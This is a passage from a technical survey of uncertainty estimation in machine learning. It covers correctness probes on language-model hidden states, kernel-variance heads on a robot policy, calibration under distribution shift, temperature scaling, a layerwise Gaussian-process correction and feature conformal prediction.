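The probe lost some accuracy when it was trained on factual questions and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse. When it was transferred to or from commonsense reasoning, it did barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern with smaller losses. Training on two datasets together helped little. When Ha and Vo plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the factual and reading datasets lay closer to each other than to the commonsense ones.

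Probes may fail on new tasks because right and wrong answers differ along different directions in different tasks. Eusebi and colleagues cite evidence that these directions are largely orthogonal across tasks. If a linear probe has learned one direction, and right and wrong answers in a new task differ only along an orthogonal one, the probe's score can't separate them and its AUROC is 0.5. The judge probes of Radharapu and colleagues stayed well calibrated on JudgeBench, but the task there was still to compare two responses.

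Ha and Vo address this by adding a few features of the model's output whose meaning does not depend on the task. For multiple-choice questions, these are the four option probabilities in descending order and their entropy. For short answers, they are the average and maximum across tokens of the negative log probability and of the entropy. These features raised accuracy in 33 of 36 transfer tests. The gains were largest for short answers, where some probes performed nearly as well as one trained on the test dataset.

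With the repair, calibration error (ECE) rose in 30 of the same 36 tests. For the probe transferred from SQuAD to TriviaQA, for example, it rose from 0.082 to 0.154. Ha and Vo treat differences of this size as negligible and note that recalibration could reduce them.

They also expected the output features to help more if the probe kept only the 300 hidden units most correlated with correctness. This happened in seven of nine tests for three of the four combinations of model and question type, but only in three of nine for Llama2 on multiple-choice questions. In the successful cases, the random forest gave the output features the most weight. On SWAG with Llama2, it gave the hidden units more weight, and transfer was worse. These results leave it unclear whether the hidden state contributes anything to transfer. A probe on the output features alone would answer this.

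None of these correctness probes estimates the epistemic uncertainty of its own prediction. A GP probe would, and its variance might help detect questions from an unfamiliar task. This would only work if the new task's activations differed overall from those of the training tasks, not just in how right answers differ from wrong ones.

### Kernel-variance heads on a robot policy

Computing a GP's variance requires no labels if the goal is not to predict correctness. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots. A vision–language–action policy is a network trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position into movements. The uncertainty estimate should show which situations the demonstrations cover badly, so that the robot can ask for help or for more demonstrations.

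The usual method is to train at least two policies and measure how much they disagree. Keller and colleagues instead attach a "kernel-variance head" to a single frozen policy, SmolVLA. They run observations from the training demonstrations through the policy, store the resulting vectors $Z$, and score a new vector $z$ by

$$u(z) = \kappa(z, z) - \kappa(z, Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\kappa(Z, z),$$

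where $\kappa$ is an RBF kernel with a signal variance of 1 and $K$ contains the kernel values between the stored vectors. This is the latent variance $v_*$ of a GP with a noise variance of $\lambda$. Fitting the head takes one pass over the stored observations and one matrix factorisation, with no gradient steps. The score is close to 1 far from all demonstrations and falls to $\lambda/(1 + \lambda)$, or 0.001 for $\lambda = 0.001$, at an isolated stored vector.

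The choice of vector matters more than the formula. Keller and colleagues tested two:

- KV-CTX uses the last layer of the vision-language part. It averages the token vectors of each of the two cameras and of the instruction, and appends the robot's eight state values, which gives 2,888 numbers. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512.
- KV-DEC uses the last hidden state of the part that generates the movements, averaged over 50 movement steps, which gives 480 numbers.

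Both then rescale the vectors by their covariance, so the kernel depends on Mahalanobis distance. The length-scale comes from typical distances between stored vectors.

The main test used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The initial policy had been trained on demonstrations for only three of them. In each of 15 rounds, every method requested five demonstrations for situations with a high uncertainty score, and the policy trained on them. A separate test let the robot refer uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy. In that test, a score of 0 matches random referral and 1 matches the best possible choice in hindsight. VFD and GU are uncertainty scores based on disagreement between two policies.

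| Method | Correlation with failure across tasks | Success after 75 requests | Referral score | Extra computation per round (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | – | 54.7% | 0 | – |
| VFD | 0.75 | 61.9% | 0.48 | 43.8 |
| GU | 0.66 | 64.4% | 0.42 | 44.6 |
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 61.8% | 0.51 | 12.0 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | 0.82 | – | 0.52 | – |

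The heads perform about as well as the two-policy scores but need far less computation. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with KV-CTX and 38.8 minutes with VFD. With three training runs per method, the differences in success among the uncertainty-guided methods are too small to rank them.

The heads did well at requesting demonstrations partly because they never requested duplicates. The procedure allowed a method to request a demonstration that the policy already had. Once a head has stored a demonstration, its variance there is minimal, so all 75 requests brought new demonstrations. VFD got 69 new demonstrations on average and random requests got 46.

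The last row of the table weakens the other two results, because counting the demonstrations for each task predicts failure and guides referral at least as well as any uncertainty score. The initial policy almost always failed the seven tasks without demonstrations, so any score that recognises those tasks does well. The heads would be useful for new tasks or scenes, where the count is not available. Within a task, no score was much better than random, and the best referral score was 0.11. After ten rounds, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated runs of the same situation, which no score computed beforehand could predict.

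Keller and colleagues therefore created differences within tasks by altering the inputs, for instance by rewording the instruction or blacking out a camera, and trained the stronger policy on the same kinds of alteration. The within-task referral score then rose to 0.46 for KV-DEC and 0.40 for both KV-CTX and VFD.

Separate heads for each input can also show which input is unfamiliar. A head that uses only the instruction's vectors, taken before the network mixes the inputs, detects a paraphrased instruction with an AUROC of 1.00, while the camera heads stay at 0.50. However, separate heads miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs. When the instruction came from another task and named objects absent from the scene, all of them scored 0.50, while KV-DEC scored 1.00.

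The whole-policy heads also miss some errors. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 centimetres, a head on the eight state values detected the error perfectly, but KV-CTX did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its vector contains the same eight values among 2,888, but the averaging and compression probably obscure them.

A high variance does not imply failure either. Mild image noise raised the scores of the camera heads without reducing success. Among the alterations that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail completely. The policy may also fail when the variance is low, because a low variance shows only that the demonstrations included similar situations, not that the policy learned to handle them. All of this evidence comes from one policy in simulation, so how the heads behave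 on a physical robot is still unknown.

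## Testing and correcting calibration

The variance Keller and colleagues computed for a robot policy ranks situations from familiar to unfamiliar. Anyone acting on a prediction also needs to know how often such predictions are wrong, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Equal ranking, unequal calibration

Suppose a classifier labels 50 clean and 50 blurred images, and gets 90% of the clean ones and 50% of the blurred ones right. The table compares two confidence scores for these predictions.

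| Score | Confidence, clean | Confidence, blurred | AUROC, blurred against clean | AUROC, wrong against right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Both scores rank the images in the same order, so their AUROCs are identical. But score B assigns 95% confidence to images that the classifier gets wrong half the time. GAPA's results on MNIST were similar, with a better AUROC but roughly three times the ECE.

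*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's calibration and its ability to identify its own errors as separate properties. It adds a third property, whether either one persists when the inputs change.

### What a Gaussian-process variance assumes

A GP's variances are calibrated if the targets behave like draws from its prior plus noise. This requires a suitable kernel and hyperparameters, and features that do not depend on the targets being modelled.

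A wrong length-scale alone can break calibration. In the one-point example, a GP with length-scale 1 gives a latent variance of 0.29 at feature distance 0.5. If the true function has a length-scale of 0.5, the average squared error of the prediction is 0.73, 2.5 times that variance. The variance still rises with distance, so the mistake may not show up in the AUROC.

A suitable kernel can be hard to find. Lehmann and colleagues fitted sparse GP classifiers to the features of frozen image models. With a Matérn kernel, the fits were unstable for several of the models, so they switched to a linear kernel, which was more reliable but does not measure distance from the data.

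The assumption about the features fails if the GP uses the network's own training data, as in the deep Vecchia ensemble, because training has already fitted the features to the targets in that data, including their noise.

Suppose the targets of 100 training examples are pure noise with variance 1, and training picks whichever of 1,000 random features correlates best with them. The best correlation will typically be about 0.33. A linear model on that feature explains 11% of the variance in the training data and therefore estimates a noise variance of 0.89. On new data the feature is useless, and the model's predictions raise the error variance from 1 to about 1.11. A real network searches a far larger space of features, so the gap between estimated and actual error can be much larger.

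Held-out data fix this problem but not a shift in the inputs. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to classify astronomical objects from simulated brightness measurements. Its accuracy was 70.6% on training data, 58.6% on validation data and 30.4% on test data. Validation data can reveal only the first drop, because the test set contains fainter and more distant objects and some classes absent from training.

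### Single-pass methods under gradual shift

The papers that introduced single-pass methods such as SNGP and DDU mostly tested whether the methods detect images from another dataset. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) instead kept the task the same, gradually degraded the images, and tested whether the uncertainty still indicated which predictions were wrong.

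They call this property calibration, but most of the methods don't output probabilities, so they measure it by the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Their results therefore show how well the methods rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

For image classification, they used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using Cityscapes-C, which applies the same corruptions to real photographs, and CARLA-C, which contains driving-simulator images with a progressively lower sun and heavier rain. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

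| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

MIR trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input and then fits a density to the features, as DDU does. DUQ reached 0.773 on CIFAR-10-C but did not converge on CIFAR-100 or on the street scenes.

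SNGP is the only single-pass method here that beats softmax entropy on more than one dataset. The two are practically equal on CARLA-C, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP is consistently better. The density scores do worst, and DDU's density is slightly worse than guessing on CARLA-C.

Postels and colleagues explain that a density does not depend on the prediction. A darker street may look unusual but still be easy to label, and an ambiguous object may have ordinary features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which is designed to use softmax entropy alongside the density, because this test used the density alone. Still, it shows that a method can detect unfamiliar images well but predict errors poorly.

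Stronger regularization did not reliably help either. On rotated MNIST digits, only MIR's error ranking clearly improved as its regularization increased. Postels and colleagues suspect that the distance-preserving methods suffer because they rely on Euclidean distance between images.

Newer comparisons are smaller or test different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP kept its accuracy and calibration on familiar images and detected unfamiliar ones substantially better than a standard network or Monte Carlo dropout. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) compares DDU with an SNGP variant on predicting where a particle beam stays stable. DDU was slightly better on the full test set, but in two accelerator configurations it was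 more uncertain in the stable region than in the unstable one, and in another its estimates were unreliable. The SNGP variant, which models class-dependent noise, gave more plausible maps, though a few configurations are weak evidence for a general ranking.

The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under distribution shift. It also recommends comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, since much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes from training several networks.

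Lehmann and colleagues ran the most useful recent test for frozen networks. They took 16 image encoders, eight of them pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, and put a linear probe on each for four classification datasets. They added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at cloud severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5, while the probes stayed confident. At severity 3, the average ECE was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the general-purpose ones, compared with below 0.04 for both on clean images.

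Severe corruption also made confidence less useful for ranking predictions. Discarding the 10% least confident predictions raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but the gain fell to about zero under severe corruption. An encoder's calibration on clean images also barely predicted its calibration under cloud. Across the 16 encoders, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

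Replacing the linear probe with a GP roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but raised it from 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images. A probe that was less confident about every image would produce the same pattern, so it is unclear whether the GP detected that the cloudy images were unfamiliar, especially as its kernel was linear.

The hidden layers may explain the overconfidence. The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption than those of the general-purpose encoders. When the features barely change, neither does the probe's confidence, and a GP on the same features would probably have the same problem. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, was the least overconfident even though its features changed just as little.

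### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction replaces the softmax of the class scores $z$ with

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T).$$

The temperature $T$ is the value that minimises the NLL on held-out labelled data. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the favoured class gets a probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. Changing $T$ never changes the predicted class, and with two classes it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so temperature scaling can correct calibration but cannot fix a poor ranking.

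Temperature scaling works well on familiar data for the little compute it needs, and on CIFAR-10 its ECE is close to that of probabilistic skip connections. It cannot adapt to a shift, because it applies the same $T$ to every input. Lehmann and colleagues fitted $T$ on 400 clean images per dataset. At cloud severity 3, the average ECE of the satellite encoders was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Averaging five linear probes helped somewhat at that severity, but it increased the ECE of one encoder at severity 5.

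One remedy is to let the correction depend on how familiar the input looks, as measured by a density. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does this for networks that locate objects in 3D around a car. On corrupted sensor data, ordinary post-hoc calibration barely improved on no calibration, while calibrators that also used a density did consistently better. The density-based calibrators also improved classification calibration when fitted on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore.

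Temperature scaling can also fail on clean data if the held-out set is too easy. Lee and Kim trained a small convolutional network on radar images of military vehicles, and it classified every validation image correctly. When every answer is right, lowering $T$ always reduces the loss, because it makes the network more confident. The optimiser stopped at $T = 0.03$, which turns the probability of 0.88 in the example above into practically 1. On the test images, scaling raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.021 and the NLL from 0.08 to 0.51.

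### A Gaussian process on several layers as a correction

Lee and Kim's own method, SAL-GP (Semantic-Aware Layerwise Gaussian Process), uses the hidden layers to decide how much to correct each prediction. The GP predicts the error in the network's confidence and leaves the predicted class alone. The method has five steps:

1. Run the fitting images through the network and record the output of five layers. For a convolutional layer, take the average or the maximum over channels at each position.
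2. For each image and layer, form an input from these features, the network's confidence $s$ and the number of the layer.
3. Set the target to $r = c - s$, where $c$ is 1 if the network was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer at confidence 0.95 gives −0.95, and a right one gives 0.05.
4. Fit one GP to the rows of all layers, with a kernel that has a shared part and a part that applies only within a layer:

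$$\kappa\bigl((x,\ell),(x',\ell')\bigr) = \kappa_{\text{shared}}(x,x') + \delta_{\ell\ell'}\,\kappa_{\text{layer}}(x,x'),$$

where $\delta_{\ell\ell'}$ is 1 if the two rows come from the same layer and 0 otherwise.

5. For a new image, predict $r$ with the shared part alone and add it to $s$.

Lee and Kim tested two versions. The results below use the better one, which adds separate kernels for the features, the confidence and the layer. The table gives the ECE on the test data, with ranges over the layers and the two kinds of pooling where these apply.

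| Network and data | Test accuracy | No correction | Temperature scaling | GP on one layer | SAL-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, radar images | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008–0.010 | 0.008–0.014 |
| All-convolutional network, radar images | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.088–0.144 | 0.085–0.122 |
| ResNet-18, radar images | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.020–0.032 | 0.030–0.032 |
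| Recurrent network, astronomical data | 30.4% | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.256–0.272 | 0.165 |

SAL-GP helps most on the astronomical data, where no single layer helps much. On ResNet-18 it is no better than most single layers, and on the small network it can be worse than no correction. Lee and Kim say its main benefit is that the user doesn't have to choose a layer in advance. That is an advantage, but the user still has to choose the pooling, which determines whether the ECE on the small network improves or worsens.

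SAL-GP's results are less favourable on NLL. For the all-convolutional network with average pooling, SAL-GP raised NLL from 1.25 to 1.40, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.04. Temperature scaling also had the lower NLL on the astronomical data (1.96 against 2.13).

The variances are not usable as error bars on the corrected confidence. For the all-convolutional network, the average variance was 0.62, or a standard deviation of 0.78, which is too large for a quantity between 0 and 1. For the recurrent network, it was 0.00001, which is too small because the corrected confidence was still off by 0.165 on average. Lee and Kim attribute this to the kernel hyperparameters. The design may also contribute, because each image appears five times with the same target and the GP treats these rows as separate observations.

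The small network made no errors on the training or validation images, so every available target $r$ was zero or positive. A GP fitted to such targets can learn little except to raise the confidence.

### Conformal prediction on hidden features

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, without assuming that the model is right. It needs $n$ labelled calibration examples that were not used in training. Each example gets a nonconformity score, such as the absolute error of the prediction. The threshold $Q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. The prediction set for a new input contains every answer whose score would be at most $Q$. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $Q$ is the 90th smallest score. With fewer than nine examples at the same $\alpha$,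 no finite threshold suffices, so the set contains every possible answer.

Teng, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction*, move this procedure to a hidden layer. They split the trained network into a lower part $f$, which produces the features, and an upper part $g$, which turns them into the prediction. The true features of an example don't exist, so they measure how far the features would have to move for the network to give the right answer:

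$$s(x, y) = \inf_{v:\, g(v) = y} \lVert v - f(x) \rVert .$$

Gradient descent from $f(x)$ finds an approximate value. The prediction set is then the image under $g$ of a ball with radius $Q$ around the new input's features:

$$C(x_*) = \{ g(v) : \lVert v - f(x_*) \rVert \le Q \}.$$

A ball of fixed size in feature space gives output intervals of varying width. For example, if a single feature $v$ is mapped to the output by $g(v) = v^2$ and the ball has radius $Q = 0.1$, the interval is 0.81 to 1.21 at $v = 1$ and 8.41 to 9.61 at $v = 3$, which is three times as wide. If $g$ is linear with a single output, all intervals have the same width and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. Using the last hidden layer of a regression network therefore offers no gain, and the network has to be split earlier.

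For a small radius, the half-width is approximately $Q$ times the length of the gradient of $g$ at the features. *Predictive Inference With Fast Feature Conformal Prediction* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this Taylor approximation to avoid the slow step of carrying the ball through the upper layers. A limitation is that the width reflects how sensitive the upper layers are at that point rather than how far the input is from the training data.

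The guarantee is exact for any finite $n$:

$$P\bigl(y_* \in C(x_*)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

Conformal prediction requires the calibration examples and the test example to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If the score function was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data, the scores of the calibration and test examples are exchangeable too. The test score is then equally likely to have any rank among them, so with 99 calibration examples it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. *Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for pairs of embeddings from a network trained to place related inputs close together.

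This method allows the features to depend on the training labels in any way, so it avoids the problem that makes a GP's variance unreliable. But it is not valid if the user chooses the layer by its results on the calibration data, because the score function then depends on that data.

Teng and colleagues tested the method at $\alpha = 0.1$. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the prediction sets contained the true class 90.0% of the time and averaged 2.14 classes, against 2.57 for RAPS, an established conformal method for classifiers. With ShuffleNet, both methods averaged about 5.05 classes. On Cityscapes, treated as a regression problem for every pixel, the average interval shrank from 40.15 to 1.03 at similar coverage. The baseline there is weak because it gives every pixel the same interval width and scores each image by its worst pixel. With an untrained network, the feature version had no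 advantage, so the gain depends on what the layers have learned.

The proof holds for any score fixed in advance, so the score could also be the prediction error divided by a GP's standard deviation. The intervals would then widen far from the training data, and their coverage would hold even if the kernel were wrong, provided the GP was fitted without the calibration examples.

The coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs. If the easy 90% of inputs are always covered and the other 10% never are, coverage is still 90%. *ConformalHDC* (2026) notes that guaranteeing coverage for each individual input is often infeasible unless there are very few possible inputs.

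The guarantee no longer holds under a shift, because cloudy test images are not exchangeable with clean calibration images. Suppose the errors on the calibration data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so a 90% interval extends 1.64 to each side of the prediction. If a shift doubles the standard deviation of the errors, the same interval covers only 59% of the true values.
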